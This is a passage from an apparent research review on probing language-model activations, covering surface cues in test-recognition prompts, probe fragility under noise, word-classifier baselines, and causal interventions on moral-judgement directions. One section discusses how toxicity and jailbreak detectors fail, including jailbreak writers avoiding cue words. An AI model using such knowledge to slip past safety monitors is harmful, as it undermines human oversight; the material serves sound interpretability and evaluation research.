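The 400 prompts used for testing also have a surface cue. The "test" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary" ones are real user requests, so a word classifier separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words like "choice". Noël therefore checked how well meaningless directions would do. One of the published directions is the average of the differences between paired prompts, and Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging them. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats.

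An arbitrary direction can do this well when two groups of prompts differ in many respects at once. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups' average activations, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations within a group, and $D$ the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the averages is typically $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/D$ and the variance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$. The $D$ cancels in their ratio:

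$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Noël's models this predicts an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, close to the observed 0.599. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers then raises the score further.

Noël doesn't conclude that models fail to recognise tests, but the results undermine comparisons of models when those comparisons use a single wording. Researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness in the same way.

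### When accuracy stops changing

A probe that has reached its highest accuracy can't show whether the model is still changing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes measuring how much noise the probe can withstand. It adds random noise to the activations and finds the smallest amount that brings accuracy below 60 percent:

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

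A low $\sigma^*$ means that the representation is fragile.

For the probe that detects morally loaded words, accuracy was 94.2 percent after 4,000 training steps and 95.3 percent after 36,000. The average $\sigma^*$ fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between those checkpoints, so it clearly distinguished them when accuracy did not. But the same noise disrupts small activations more than large ones. With each layer's activations rescaled to a standard size, $\sigma^*$ hardly changed (13.8 and 15.0). Most of the apparent growth in fragility therefore came from the scale of the activations rather than from changes in how well they separated the sentences.

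A comparison between fine-tuned models held up better. The study trained three copies of an early checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74 or 75 percent for all three. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements had a $\sigma^*$ of 1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between this copy and the one trained on fables and fairy tales ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

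### Detecting a property and representing it

A probe used to block toxic messages must classify the messages it receives correctly, whatever cue it uses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word classifiers alone reach an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxicity and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. A toxicity detector might therefore not need activations. For sentiment, however, a word classifier reached 0.83 and a method based on activations reached 0.97, presumably because word counts misclassify phrases like "not bad".

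A detector can fail when the cue it relies on stops working. For example, people who write jailbreaks can avoid the usual words. A change of format can also cause failure. When Mendi and Bent trained a probe on three-line summaries of conversations, it performed near chance on the full conversations. High accuracy can also mislead when a property is rare. In Mendi and Bent's data, staying silent is the right decision about 87 percent of the time, so a probe that always predicts silence is about 87 percent accurate but useless. Similarly, if one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector correctly classifies about 95 percent of harmful messages and 95 percent of harmless ones, about 98 percent of its alarms will be false.

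A claim about what the model represents needs different evidence. The probe should still work when the cues that usually match the label are reversed, and editing its direction should change the model's output appropriately. A claim about belief also needs cases in which the model is mistaken. Suppose a probe is trained to label statements as true or false. If the model accepts a false statement, a probe for the model's belief should output "true", but the training label is "false". High accuracy on such labels therefore can't show that the probe tracks belief, and a perfect score would count against it if the model is mistaken about some of the statements.

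Yu and colleagues combined several of these tests. They probed five models for facts about characters in stories, including whether a character acted on purpose and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. For stories built from templates, they tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training set. In the three larger models, accuracy for purpose and duty approached 90 percent, and the probes beat a word classifier at most layers.

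They then pushed the activations along each probe's direction just before the model named a level of responsibility or blame. Pushing towards "on purpose" should raise the level, and pushing the other way should lower it. For purpose and duty, the level moved as expected in most of the held-out questions in all five models, at layers 60 and 80 percent of the way through the network. These edits also worked better than edits along random directions or directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. The results held for the two smallest models even though their probes had not consistently beaten the word classifier, so a tie with a surface baseline doesn't show that the model doesn't use the probe's direction.

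The direction for purpose may partly encode the amount of blame, because people usually blame a character more for harm done on purpose and the activation comes from just before the model states its judgement. Yu and colleagues removed whatever each direction shared with the directions for the other facts, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. A more convincing test would be to edit the direction for purpose and then ask the model why the character acted.

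### Which controls carry over

| Control in synthetic experiments | Counterpart for natural text |
|---|---|
| Random labels | Available, and able to hold a known cue such as position fixed |
| Untrained network | Available without changes |
| Input baseline | Available, but limited to the cues its features capture |
| Intervention | Available, but without an exact forecast to compare the output with |
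| Exact belief as the probe's target | None |
| Bayes ceiling | None |
| Data in which the cue and the property are independent | Only approximate, unless researchers assign the property at random |

An input baseline is weaker on natural text than in X's experiments with hidden Markov models, where the last four symbols held nearly all the information relevant to the state. No list of word counts and lengths captures nearly as much of the relevant information in a page of prose, so a probe that beats the baseline may be using a cue that the baseline missed. The baseline also cannot replace the ceiling. If a word classifier reaches 73 percent, the best possible accuracy is at least about 73 percent, but the result does not show how much higher it is.

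Random assignment comes closest to restoring the advantages of synthetic data. When developers choose at random which questions to add to a model's training data, they know which ones were added, and surface features of the questions can match that property only by chance. Jerpelea's planted directions did something similar for prose. But researchers can use this approach only for properties they control, such as whether a question appears in the training data. They can't decide which of a stranger's sentences are sarcastic.
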